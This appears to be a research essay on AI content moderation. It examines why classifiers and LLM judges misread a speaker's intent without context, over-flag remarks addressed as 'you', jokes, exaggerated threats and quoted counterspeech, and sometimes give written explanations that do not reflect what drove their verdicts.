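Matching readers to authors gave a small but statistically significant improvement. Adding the author's demographic details to the models' prompts helped marginally. For grief, sadness and curiosity, people similar to the author did at least as well as the models.

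The scores look low partly because the task is hard. With 28 options, a reader who chooses "annoyance" when the author chose "anger" gets no credit. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are several generations old, and newer ones may read emotion better. Emotion also differs from intent, since a commenter can be furious and still mean only to warn someone. But a system that wrongly detects anger in a remark is more likely to mistake it for an insult.

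### What a reference label records

Moderation datasets usually don't record the author's own account of what a remark meant, so their reference labels come entirely from outsiders, like Oprea and Magdy's raters.

The toxicity labels in Civil Comments, the archive of news comments that Yue and Vance used, don't show when raters were unsure. Raters, usually four to a comment, saw each comment on its own and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Only the first two answers count towards a toxic label, so a comment that every rater finds hard to judge gets the same label as one that every rater finds harmless. The raters' doubt may be the most useful thing they could report about a remark shown without its conversation.

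Those raters were judging toxicity, not what the writer meant. For *Social Bias Frames*, a collection of about 45,000 social media posts, Sap and colleagues (2020) asked raters, among other questions, whether the writer had intended to be offensive. The possible answers included "probably" and "probably not". This is better than ignoring intent, and it lets a model separate offence that seems deliberate from offence that seems accidental. But the raters didn't know the writers, so their answers are guesses. A model trained on them predicts what a stranger would suppose the writer intended.

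Wang and colleagues credited 20 dataset papers with mentioning intent in their instructions, but an instruction to consider intent does not tell a rater what the author's intent was. They also note a conflict between inferring intent well and getting raters to agree. Extra context gives people more to interpret, and they may interpret it differently, although a lack of context can cause disagreement too. A project that treats high agreement as a sign of good labels therefore has some reason to show its raters less context, because people who share a stereotype about a phrase will easily agree about it when they see nothing else.

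As in moderation, researchers who build dialogue systems rely on overhearers to label their data, and they train and evaluate the systems from the same position, as *It Couldn't Help but Overhear* notes. In the paper, Madureira and Schlangen argue that this leaves out much of how people come to understand each other, and they doubt that systems can properly learn from such data how people check and correct that understanding.

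### A perfect score for the wrong reading

If the raters' majority votes on those 459 iSarcasm tweets were used as a benchmark's reference labels, a system that reproduced the votes exactly would get a perfect F-score of 1. A system that identified every author's intent correctly would get 0.616, because it would be marked wrong on all 76 tweets where the raters misread the author. A developer choosing between the two by score would therefore pick the system that is worse at identifying intent.

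If a model became better than human raters at recognising a friendly jibe, its score would fall on a benchmark that treats their labels as correct. Collecting more votes from the same sort of rater wouldn't help, since that only gives a more precise estimate of what strangers think. The developer would need evidence beyond the raters' judgments, such as the author's explanation or the addressee's reply.

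A high agreement score can also hide errors that the labels could reveal. Yue and Vance studied whether a model's labels would support the same conclusions about a forum as the raters' labels do, for example about whether toxicity rises as replies get deeper. They proved that a model could have a kappa of 0.9 with the raters, far higher than Oprea and Magdy's raters had with each other, and its labels could still show toxicity rising or falling steeply where the raters' labels show a slight decline. The result depends on where the remaining errors fall, which a single overall score cannot show. A platform would have the same problem if its model were right about most comments but wrong about most jokes between friends.

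### When a stranger's impression is what counts

One can reply that none of this matters for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined by a comment's likely effect on readers. People who leave a conversation because of a comment usually haven't asked its author to explain it, and most readers of a news site's comments are strangers to each other. Asking some of these people is a sensible way to find out how a remark strikes them. Li and colleagues criticise outsiders' labels for emotions and opinions, but say that outsiders are appropriate for toxicity and hate speech, where a range of impressions is useful.

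The reply is correct but limited in scope. A benchmark of impressions is a fair test of a system that predicts impressions, and the Civil Comments labels are not wrong merely because some commenters meant well.

However, the raters need to resemble the people who would normally read the comment. People who read a comment on a news site can normally see what it answers, and regular readers may know that two commenters always talk to each other that way. The Civil Comments raters had neither kind of context, so their votes record how a comment strikes someone who reads it on its own, as most of its readers do not. The outvoted raters may also be the ones most like the readers who would leave the discussion.

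The defence also covers only rules about effects. When a platform allows a slur because the speaker was condemning it, or punishes a threat because the speaker meant it, a stranger's impression becomes evidence of the speaker's intent. How good that evidence is depends on the remark. A stranger's impression of an elaborate racist insult will nearly always match the author's purpose. The two are most likely to differ on short, ambiguous comments, which are the ones platforms most need help with.

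## How does a model reach a verdict on a remark without its context?

A system that receives only a remark has the words and what it learned in training about how people use such words, but no record of what the speaker meant. A trained classifier uses these to produce a score, and an LLM judge uses them to answer a question. In both cases, the verdict depends on how the words are usually used, not on what happened in the conversation.

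### From words to a score

A trained classifier splits the text into words or parts of words, represents each as a list of numbers, and combines them through many layers of arithmetic into a single score between 0 and 1. During training, software compares the score for each example with the raters' label and adjusts the model slightly to bring them closer. After training, text that resembles what raters called toxic gets a high score. Perspective was trained on 38 million records, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

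The speaker's purpose plays no part in the verdict. Jigsaw describes its Perspective models as scoring the "perceived impact" a text may have in a conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on readers, while the instructions to the raters who labeled the training data accepted either one. A rater could mark a blunt remark between friends as toxic for its rudeness alone, and the model would learn from that label as from any other.

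### From a question to a verdict

An LLM judge generates its answer piece by piece, as a continuation of the prompt and the comment. Yue and Vance gave several models the same four options that the crowd raters had chosen from. For open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, they recorded the probability of the two toxic answers. This probability is not guaranteed to match how often such comments are toxic, even though it looks like a classifier's score. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it exceeded one half for 57% of the news comments, while the raters had called 7.6% of the same comments toxic.

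Other judges work from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open model that takes a developer's policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and then gives a decision. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy, whereas a classifier needs retraining. OpenAI's technical report on the model (2025) says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It also says that this kind of reasoning is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version assesses. In such a pipeline, a veiled threat that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger model.

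The same judge can also label the same comment differently on another run. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 relabel a sample in a later batch, 2.4% of its flags changed.

Instructing a model to consider intent gives it no new information about the speaker, so it still has to infer the speaker's purpose from the words, as human raters do.

### Averaging over conversations the system cannot see

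Probability theory gives a precise account of how much the words alone can support. Let h stand for hostile intent, x for the words and c for the context:

P(h | x) = Σ P(h | x, c) × P(c | x), summed over every context c

The left side is the chance that the speaker was hostile, given only the words. On the right, P(h | x, c) is that chance given the context as well, and P(c | x) is how often those words come from that context. The formula multiplies the two for each context and adds up the results.

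For "Yes you are", P(h | x, c) is close to 1 after "I'm not a liar" and close to 0 in the friendly exchanges. Given only the three words, the probability of hostility is between these values and depends on how common each kind of exchange is. A probability that is correct across all uses of the phrase can therefore be badly wrong for each one.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a certain jibe appears in 10% of hostile exchanges and 1% of harmless ones. People use it both in arguments between strangers, where 20% of exchanges are hostile, and in chat among regulars, where 2% are.

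| | Strangers arguing | Regulars chatting | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Hostile exchanges | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Jibe used with hostility | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Jibe used without hostility | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Chance that the jibe is hostile | 71% | 17% | 55% |

A system that knows the setting can estimate the chance that the jibe is hostile at 71% among strangers and 17% among the regulars. A system that learned from both settings but sees only the jibe has to give every use the same score, 55%, so no threshold can separate the two settings. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 118 uses among the regulars, 98 of which are harmless. With a threshold of 0.7, it passes every use, including the 200 hostile ones among strangers.

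The system's output also depends on the mix of training data. If it had been trained on nine exchanges among regulars for every one between strangers, it would output 28% and rate the strangers' hostile jibes as fairly safe.

The example assumes that in both settings the jibe is ten times as likely to come from a hostile speaker as from a friendly one. Among friends who insult each other for fun, it might be more likely to come from a friendly speaker, and the gap between the settings would be even wider. A more capable model can use subtler clues in the wording to rule out some of the conversations a remark might have come from, but greater capability doesn't help when the wording fits several of them equally well.

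Trained classifiers fall short of even this average because they learn from raters who also had to guess the context. The weights also come from training data that may not resemble the forum where the classifier is used, or the way some of its users write.

Perspective's scores show how much the assumed share of toxic comments matters. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub question about another set of toxicity models, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading, even though it comes from the tool's own documentation. If the scores are based on an even split between toxic and non-toxic text, as Hartmann and colleagues say, a score of 0.8 represents odds of four to one that a comment from such a balanced set is toxic. On a forum where 7.5% of comments are toxic, a comment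 with the same score would have about a 24% chance of being toxic. Even that figure supposes that the scores were accurate on the balanced set, which is doubtful.

An LLM judge generates a likely answer and does not necessarily compute anything like this sum. Its developers may also have trained it to be cautious about certain subjects. The formula describes which conclusions the words can justify, so experiments are needed to find out how a judge actually interprets them.

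### Flags without offensive words

A model may flag a harmless remark because it reacts to swearing and slurs. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how far this explains mistaken flags. From three datasets, including Civil Comments and *Social Bias Frames*, they collected comments that human raters had not marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained an insult, a slur or profanity. GPT-4o then judged each comment twice, once with a yes or no and once with a rating from 1 to 5.

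In the Civil Comments sample, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 49% of the harmless comments that contained an offensive word and to 5.6% of those that didn't. But harmless comments without offensive words were about twenty times as common, so they accounted for 70% of the sample's false positives.

Wang, Yu and colleagues say that roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive words. Their counts for the three datasets together show that this depends on how they asked and where they drew the line:

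| What counts as a flag | False positives without offensive words |
|---|---|
| Answer of "yes" | 42% |
| Rating of 3 or more | 54% |
| Rating of 4 or more | 24% |

The model's strongest judgments were therefore mostly about comments with offensive words, which accounted for a smaller share of its milder judgments. Some of these "false positives" may be rater errors, or comments whose offensive words GPT-4o-mini missed.

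The team then compared eleven models on Civil Comments: three from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, two versions of Claude 3.5, and six open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. All of them flagged harmless comments more often when an offensive word was present. The commercial models had fewer false positives than the open ones, and larger models had fewer than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled "Yes you are." toxic when it received the comment alone.

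These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Models probably still mistakenly flag remarks that contain no offensive word, since recent ones over-flag comments containing the word "you".

### Asking the model for the missing scene

A model may flag an innocuous sentence because it associates the sentence with a hostile situation. To look for such associations, Wang, Yu and colleagues collected harmless comments that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 8B had flagged. Each comment had fewer than ten words and no offensive terms. They kept up to 5,000 comments per model. They had only 1,210 for GPT-4 Turbo, but reached the limit or came very close for the other two.

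The researchers then asked the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, who was most likely to make each comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", it described someone in a heated online debate replying to another user's argument.

The researchers then measured which topics the scenes added. Software identified 17 recurring topics in the scenes, such as politics, debate and the workplace, and the researchers added eight general ones about race, gender and party. Another model represented every topic, comment and scene as a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings had similar lists. For each pair of comment and scene, the researchers subtracted the comment's similarity to a topic from the scene's similarity to it. A positive result means the scene is closer to the topic than the comment is.

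The Topic Amplification Index is the share of positive results minus the share of negative ones, after some smoothing. If 80% of a model's scenes moved towards politics and 20% moved away, the index for politics would be 0.6. The index counts slight and drastic shifts equally, so it measures how consistently a topic appears, not how strongly.

A topic can have a high index without being linked to mistakes, because scenes about online comments are bound to mention the internet. Media, internet, entertainment and radio did score highest. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with 5,000 harmless comments that each model had correctly passed, and subtracted that index from the first. In all three models, the differences were largest for debate, conspiracy and politics. Education had a higher index for the correctly passed comments. GPT-4 Turbo made far fewer mistakes than the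 other two models, but its scenes for false positives showed stronger topic associations than theirs.

None of this is evidence of how the models reached their verdicts. The model wrote the scene in response to a separate request, after flagging the remark, and the researchers warn against treating it as a trace of the model's reasoning. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo flagged "doubtful any brain damage will be noticeable", but the scene it wrote has a television viewer joking about a clumsy character's minor accident. If that scene had determined the verdict, the comment would presumably have passed.

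### Supplying a scene instead

A better test is to change the setting and see whether the verdict changes. Wang, Yu and colleagues put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:", before 5,000 harmless comments. The neutral version replaced the topic and the speaker with "something" and "someone". The table shows the percentage of comments that each model then flagged.

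| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60 | 1.36 | 5.74 |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76 | 2.14 | 6.62 |

The effects were small, about one percentage point or less. The largest was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which flagged 107 comments (just over 2%) when the supposed speaker was a Republican and 49 with the neutral introduction. The workplace introduction lowered Llama's flagging rate.

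So the setting can change some verdicts, but it explains few of the false positives. The introductions changed both the speaker and the topic, so it's hard to say which mattered. Such a shift isn't necessarily a fault, because the introduction supplies part of c in the formula, and a judge that ignored it would be ignoring context. It would be a fault if the judge were more suspicious of a politician's words than politicians' actual remarks warrant, but the experiment doesn't measure that.

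### Does a written explanation reveal the real reason?

An LLM judge can also write an explanation of its verdict. It generates the explanation in the same way as the verdict, but the two may depend on different features of the comment.

Wang, Yu and colleagues asked for explanations before they turned to scenes. For the comment "Can you read?", GPT's explanation was that the speaker probably wanted to belittle someone's intelligence. This repeats the accusation without giving a reason to favor it over reading the comment as a sincere question. The prompt partly caused this, because it asked the model to explain why the comment "is toxic" and did not let it reconsider that label.

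Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. Each text carried an irrelevant label, for example that its author was educated or that it dated from 1950, and the researchers then swapped the labels. On creative writing, labelling a text as recent instead of old changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing it by 71 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 16. Neither model mentioned the date in any of its explanations.

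There were exceptions on factual questions, where Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and ethnicity in 46%, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly affected its choices. An explanation can therefore omit a factor that influenced the choice or cite one that had little effect. These models are old and the task was not moderation, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports similar findings for newer reasoning models, which often didn't mention hints that had clearly influenced their answers. OpenAI also warns that its safeguard models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they received.

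In content moderation, one way to check a model's explanation of its verdict is to remove the words it quotes and see whether the verdict changes. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) applies this test to seven models and scores the results from 0 to 1. For a hateful verdict, the score is high when the quoted words matter to the verdict; for a harmless one, it is high when removing them makes little difference. On HateCheck, a test set of plainly worded examples, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Mistral 7B scored 0.16. Mistral 7B still labelled 85% of the examples correctly, so a model can often be right while quoting words that had little to do with its verdict. A high score for a hateful verdict shows that the quoted words affected it, but not that the explanation is right about what the speaker meant.

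Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, directly examined the purposes that models attribute to speakers. In September 2026 they gave four current models HateCheck sentences that were identical except for the group they named. One of the models, Hy4 Preview, passed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but called the sentence hate speech against a group when "trans people" replaced "women". Of the 30 sentence patterns where it missed hostility towards women, 22 showed this contrast. The wording gives no reason to read one speaker as annoyed with a person and the other as hostile to a group.

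Wang and Song treat a model's explanations as its stated criteria, not as the mechanism behind its verdict. In one case, though, the explanation is believable because the verdicts changed when they changed the definition of hate speech. They added HateCheck's definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic but not immigration status. The gap for women did not change significantly, but Hy4 stopped flagging 13 statements about immigrants that it had flagged before, and its explanation was that the definition didn't list immigrants. Yue and Vance likewise established the effect of "you" by editing the pronoun, not by relying on the model's explanation.

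How well a judge's stated confidence separates its correct verdicts from its mistakes also varies by model. Wang and Song asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each verdict. On HateCheck, a randomly chosen correct verdict by GLM-5.3-Flash has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 92% of the time. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash the figure is 78%, and 84% of its mistakes came with a confidence of at least 0.9. A platform that sends only low-confidence verdicts to a human would catch many of GLM-5.3-Flash's errors but few of MiniMax M3.1 Flash's.

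Explanations are least reliable when the model has misclassified a text, which is when a moderator most needs them. *Explain the Flag* (2026), an evaluation of hate-speech explanations in English, French and Greek, reports that explanations of misclassified texts tended to add material, some of it irrelevant, to justify the verdict. Human reviewers also noticed that explanations occasionally exaggerated how toxic a text was. These explanations could still be fluent, so their style does little to help a moderator spot the problem.

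Asking a second model whether the reasons are correct does not help much either. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of refused requests. Three LLM judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations one of the top two marks for correctness, but these marks were barely related to whether an explanation was faithful. One judge did far better when asked whether changing the stated facts would change the outcome. That question had an exact answer for those requests, but it usually does not have one in a dispute over what someone meant.

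An explanation can still help a moderator who can see the thread, because the moderator can check the stated reading against it. If the model writes that the speaker wanted to humiliate a stranger, but the thread shows two old friends, the flag is wrong regardless of how the model reached it. The explanation is less useful to the commenter, because the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. A commenter who rewords the remark to address that reason may get the same verdict again.

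## Which harmless remarks do the systems flag?

The systems flag some harmless remarks much more often than others. The simplest and best-measured case is a remark that addresses somebody as "you". The systems also mistakenly flag jokes, exaggerated threats and quoted insults, but researchers have measured these errors less well, and the results depend on who decided what each remark meant.

### Remarks that contain "you"

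Claude Haiku 5.5 flags many harmless comments that contain second-person words. For example, it called a recommendation of an "awesome article" toxic until "they" replaced "you". Yue and Vance counted the second-person words ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) in 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. They then looked only at comments that the crowd raters had not called toxic, so every flag in this table is a false positive.

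| | No second-person word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The last row shows how often a randomly chosen rater called a comment toxic when most of the other raters did not. The rise appears within each of five bands of comment length, so it doesn't occur just because long comments contain more second-person words and more chances to offend.

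Comments that contain "you" may differ from others in other ways, such as by asking a question or disagreeing with someone, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. They used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and so on. They made the opposite change in comments that referred to someone as "they" and contained no "you". The models labelled both versions of each comment.

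| Edit | Comments | Flagged by Haiku 5.5 | Flagged by Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you" to "they" | Harmless, deep in a thread | 28.4% → 19.5% | 33.6% → 21.9% |
| | Harmless, opening a thread | 22.7% → 19.9% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
| | Toxic | 74.0% → 65.1% | 78.8% → 70.2% |
| "they" to "you" | Harmless, deep in a thread | 9.8% → 14.6% | 13.8% → 20.1% |
| | Harmless, opening a thread | 17.0% → 22.1% | 17.6% → 23.6% |
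| | Toxic | 63.1% → 68.6% | 70.8% → 75.1% |

Removing "you" reduced flags and adding it increased them, so the pronoun itself causes some of them. It is far from the only cause, since removing it eliminated about three in ten of Haiku's flags on harmless deep replies. "Deep" means at least two replies down, and "harmless" means that fewer than a fifth of the raters voted toxic. A platform can't simply remove the pronoun before moderation, because the models would then miss more toxic comments.

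Changing "you" to "they" can also change what a remark does. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as toxic, though no rater did, and then passed the version with "they". Both verdicts could be reasonable, because an insult to someone's face may be more likely to drive that person away than the same insult about somebody absent. No human judged the edited comments. Haiku's flag on "You're lecturing a fence post" is easier to call a mistake, because the writer is probably telling someone that their opponent isn't worth the effort.

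All seven language models in the study were more likely to flag harmless comments that used words like "you" several times. Besides the two Claude models, Yue and Vance tested five open ones from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Granite and Llama families. To compare the models fairly, they had each one flag about as many comments as the crowd had called toxic. Depending on the model, a harmless comment that used such words at least four times was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to get a flag as one that never used them. For older classifiers, the ratio was 1.0 to 3.2.

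Haiku also over-flagged remarks containing "you" on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, though by less. It did not do so in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns address the other party. The models may have learned to associate "you" with quarrels in comment threads, which would explain this pattern, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

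### Long threads that only look more toxic

Replies deeper in a thread are more likely to address someone. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A model that over-flags "you" will therefore label deep replies as toxic more often, whether or not they are ruder.

According to the raters, toxicity in the news comments falls by 0.12 percentage points per reply level, but according to Haiku it rises by 0.93 points. This false rise disappeared when Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words. Rewriting "you" as "they" in a 5% sample of the corpus removed two thirds of the rise.

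Many studies of online hostility ask whether toxicity rises deeper in a conversation, and most have used Perspective to answer this. A researcher who switched to Haiku would often get a different answer. In simulated studies of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku's scores led to a different conclusion from the raters' in 70% to 100% of the samples. On a platform, the same error would affect people in long exchanges with each other.

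Yue and Vance also tried to reduce the error with instructions. When they told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, the false rise grew by about a fifth. When they let the model reason at length before answering, it grew by two thirds. Adding eight examples with the raters' verdicts brought Haiku's labels slightly closer to the raters' overall but also enlarged the false rise, so a developer who chose the prompt by its agreement score would have picked one that made this error worse.

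### When the model saw the parent comment

When Yue and Vance gave the models each reply together with its parent comment, which can show whom the reply is addressing and why, the models did not treat "you" as less suspicious. With replies alone, the slope in Haiku's labels exceeded the slope in the raters' labels by 1.29 points per level. With the parent comment included, the gap grew to 1.59. Sonnet's gap hardly changed, from 1.41 to 1.42. Qwen had barely distorted the pattern when given replies alone, but it did distort the pattern when given the parent comments too.

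For 9,903 of the replies, raters who saw the parent comment also provided labels. These allow a fairer comparison with the models, because the original raters had not seen the parent. The toxicity scores from the raters who saw it fall by 0.13 points per level, while Haiku's scores, given the same parent comments, rise by 1.92 points.

The pronoun explains less of the problem here. In exchanges where the reply or its parent addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false flags. When both comments addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of the harmless replies at the first level and 50% at the fifth level or below. After the rewriting, it flagged 30% and 41%. Something else about two people answering each other leads the model to flag harmless replies as hostile, and the study does not identify it.

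Seeing the parent comment also affected how Haiku treated replies that really were toxic. It flagged 73% of those answering a civil comment and 69% of those answering a toxic one, as if abuse looked milder next to other abuse. Without the parent, it had flagged slightly more of the replies to toxic comments.

These results show only where in a thread the errors fall. Context may still reduce the number of errors or help with other kinds of remark.

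### Did the raters miss the rudeness?

Perhaps the models are right, and the raters overlooked hostility that comes with addressing someone directly. The remark about lead paint suggests that all of a comment's raters can miss an insult.

Yue and Vance looked at the 73% of harmless comments that no rater had marked as toxic or put in a more specific category such as insult. Haiku still flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. For Haiku to be right, about four in ten comments in the latter group would have to contain abuse that every rater missed.

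The pattern also appears where raters were specifically looking for attacks on the person addressed. Yue and Vance gave Haiku comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked it, as the raters had been asked, whether each comment contained a personal attack. Among comments that the raters judged to contain none, Haiku flagged those with a second-person word 7.8 percentage points more often than the others.

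The objection has some support. Among the supposedly harmless news comments, the share that the site's own moderators had rejected rose with depth, and so did the share with a vote for an attack on someone's identity. Those increases were at most a quarter as steep as the increase in Haiku's flags, so unnoticed rudeness may justify some of the flags, but most of the pattern is error. The only commercial models in the study were Claude models, so the size of the effect in GPT or Gemini models is unknown.

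### Jokes, sarcasm and mock insults

Comments that tease or exaggerate often use the same words as insults. *Moderating Harm* (2025), which compared language models with human reviewers on YouTube comments, reports that a GPT model flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", a common way to criticise a performer. It also flagged "You just gonna act like nothing happened?...", which the reviewers took as a sceptical question. The word "you" may have contributed to the second flag. Both comments are examples from an error analysis, so they don't show how often the model makes such mistakes. The reviewers, not the commenters, decided what the remarks meant.

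The same is true of much of the research on sarcasm. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with those in MUStARD++, a collection of lines from television shows labelled by observers. Averaged over sarcastic and sincere lines, GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), an earlier test called SarcasmBench found that GPT-4 did worse than smaller models trained to detect sarcasm, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning could lower performance. *The Register Gap* itself studies Nigerian public discussion, where switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm. Tests built from English alone wouldn't show whether a model can detect this signal.

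GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, and neither result measures how often a model misreads what the writer of a remark meant. Measuring that requires labels from the writers themselves, which the iSarcasmEval dataset has for tweets in English and Arabic, according to *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025). No one seems to have published a test of the 2026 models on those labels, so the models' error rate on intended sarcasm is unknown.

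In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on material that included 2,000 English text jokes. Seven volunteers labelled each joke as safe or harmful, and the harmful ones were divided into explicit jokes, which are openly toxic, and implicit jokes, whose harm a reader has to work out. The first column of the table is calculated from the paper's accuracy and detection rates.

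| Model | Safe jokes flagged | Implicitly harmful jokes passed | Explicitly harmful jokes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19% | 17% | 4% |

Gemini 3 Pro almost never flagged a safe joke, but it failed to flag more than a third of the harmful ones. Qwen, a small open model, missed few of the explicitly harmful jokes but flagged nearly a fifth of the safe ones. GPT-5.2 failed to flag 28% of the implicitly harmful jokes in Arabic, more than twice its rate in English.

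The right-hand columns come closest to measuring how often hostile remarks pass as jokes, but they probably overstate the rate. Under the written guideline, a joke counted as harmful if it touched a sensitive theme, such as sex, violence, race or religion, that could cause discomfort. One of the explicit examples is a pun about a student who takes Viagra because the professor said to study hard, which a model could pass without missing any hostility.

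The rule also makes the safe jokes unusually easy, because they had to be free of all such themes. One, about a fear of elevators, ends "I'm taking steps to avoid it". A friendly insult between people who know each other would rarely qualify. It would have been labelled harmful, and a model would have lost marks for recognising it as friendly. Sharshar and colleagues chose the rule to make labelling less subjective, which it does, but the test provides little evidence about the kind of joke that causes the most trouble in moderation.

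### Exaggerated threats

ToxicBERT flagged the threat to kill a flatmate over the dishes. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* says this happened because the classifier cannot distinguish literal from figurative language.

The instructions given to raters are a likely reason classifiers don't learn the distinction. The labelling guide in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) counts "I am going to kill you" as violence even if the sender lives across the world and could never reach the target. Yet it doesn't count an ordinary user's call for the American military to attack, because the user can't order one. The same post from the president could count. The speaker's ability to act therefore matters only in the second case. This is sensible in a way, since raters can't check where anyone lives and a target shouldn't have to. But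 a model trained on such labels is likely to treat the phrase as violent however people use it. ToxicBERT was not trained on this dataset, so the guide illustrates a labelling practice but doesn't prove why the remark about the dishes was flagged.

It is unclear how often current models flag such exaggerations. To count them, researchers would need threats whose senders have explained what they meant, and would have to judge whether to believe those explanations.

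Current models can recognise exaggeration, but not consistently. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash labelled "I really am just going to murder that woman" a "hyperbolic expression of frustration", but labelled the sentence an explicit threat of violence when "trans person" replaced "woman". A stranger could read either version as a real threat or as exasperation.

Figurative language can also make serious remarks look mild. *FigSIM* (2026), a study of memes about suicide, found that Microsoft's Azure moderation service tended to give figurative memes lower self-harm scores than literal memes that the study labels as equally severe. The study has no labels for harm, so it cannot measure how often the scores are wrong.

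On some platforms, it may not matter whether the speaker was joking. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found violent messages still visible in the chat of a gaming platform popular with children. Some looked like roleplay or escalating jokes, including one in which a player described making another's character jump from a roof. The study counts these as a problem because children can read them whatever the players meant, so a filter that recognised them as play and let them through would still have failed by that standard.

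### Quoting hate in order to object to it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, whereas "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy is using a slander, while someone who replies that the charge "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes is mentioning it. The reply is counterspeech (speech that answers or criticises hate), but it contains the same offensive phrase.

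People who deal with online hate knew this problem well. For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that monitor online hate or support its targets, and several said that moderation systems had caught posts that quoted abuse to call it out. The team wrote 3,728 short test sentences, including 173 that denounce a hateful statement by quoting it and 141 that denounce one by referring to it without quoting it.

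Perspective passed only 16% of the denouncements with a quotation and 18% of those without. It passed only 4% of negated hate, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. Two classifiers that the researchers trained passed between 27% and 33% of the denouncements. A commercial product called SiftNinja passed about 80%, but this result had little to do with recognizing quotations, since it also passed most of the hateful sentences. HateCheck leaves out jokes because the interviewees and earlier research did not agree on which jokes are hateful. It does include reclaimed slurs, which belong with the evidence on how groups of speakers differ.

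In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on hateful statements and on replies that experts had written to counter them. GPT-4 classified 8.9% of the replies as hateful, while Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether a reply used the hateful language or only mentioned it, 20% of its answers were wrong.

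They also used replies to misinformation. Across both sets, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies that it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mention. This supports the idea that mistaking mention for use causes many of the wrong flags, though some replies may be harder both to recognise as mention and to judge harmless.

Quotation marks may have made GPT-4 more likely to flag a reply. It flagged 29% of the anti-hate replies that contained them (two of seven) and 7% of the others (six of 83). These counts are too small to settle the matter, but the replies to misinformation showed a similar gap. Gligorić and colleagues expected this because people tend to use quotation marks for stronger language.

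They then gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hate does not make a text hateful, added examples, and asked it to reason step by step. The share of anti-hate replies that it flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and its detection of real hate fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. The change therefore removed most of the mistaken flags with little loss in detecting real hate, which the instruction about "you" failed to do for Haiku. The researchers acknowledge that it might also help people who disguise abuse as criticism.

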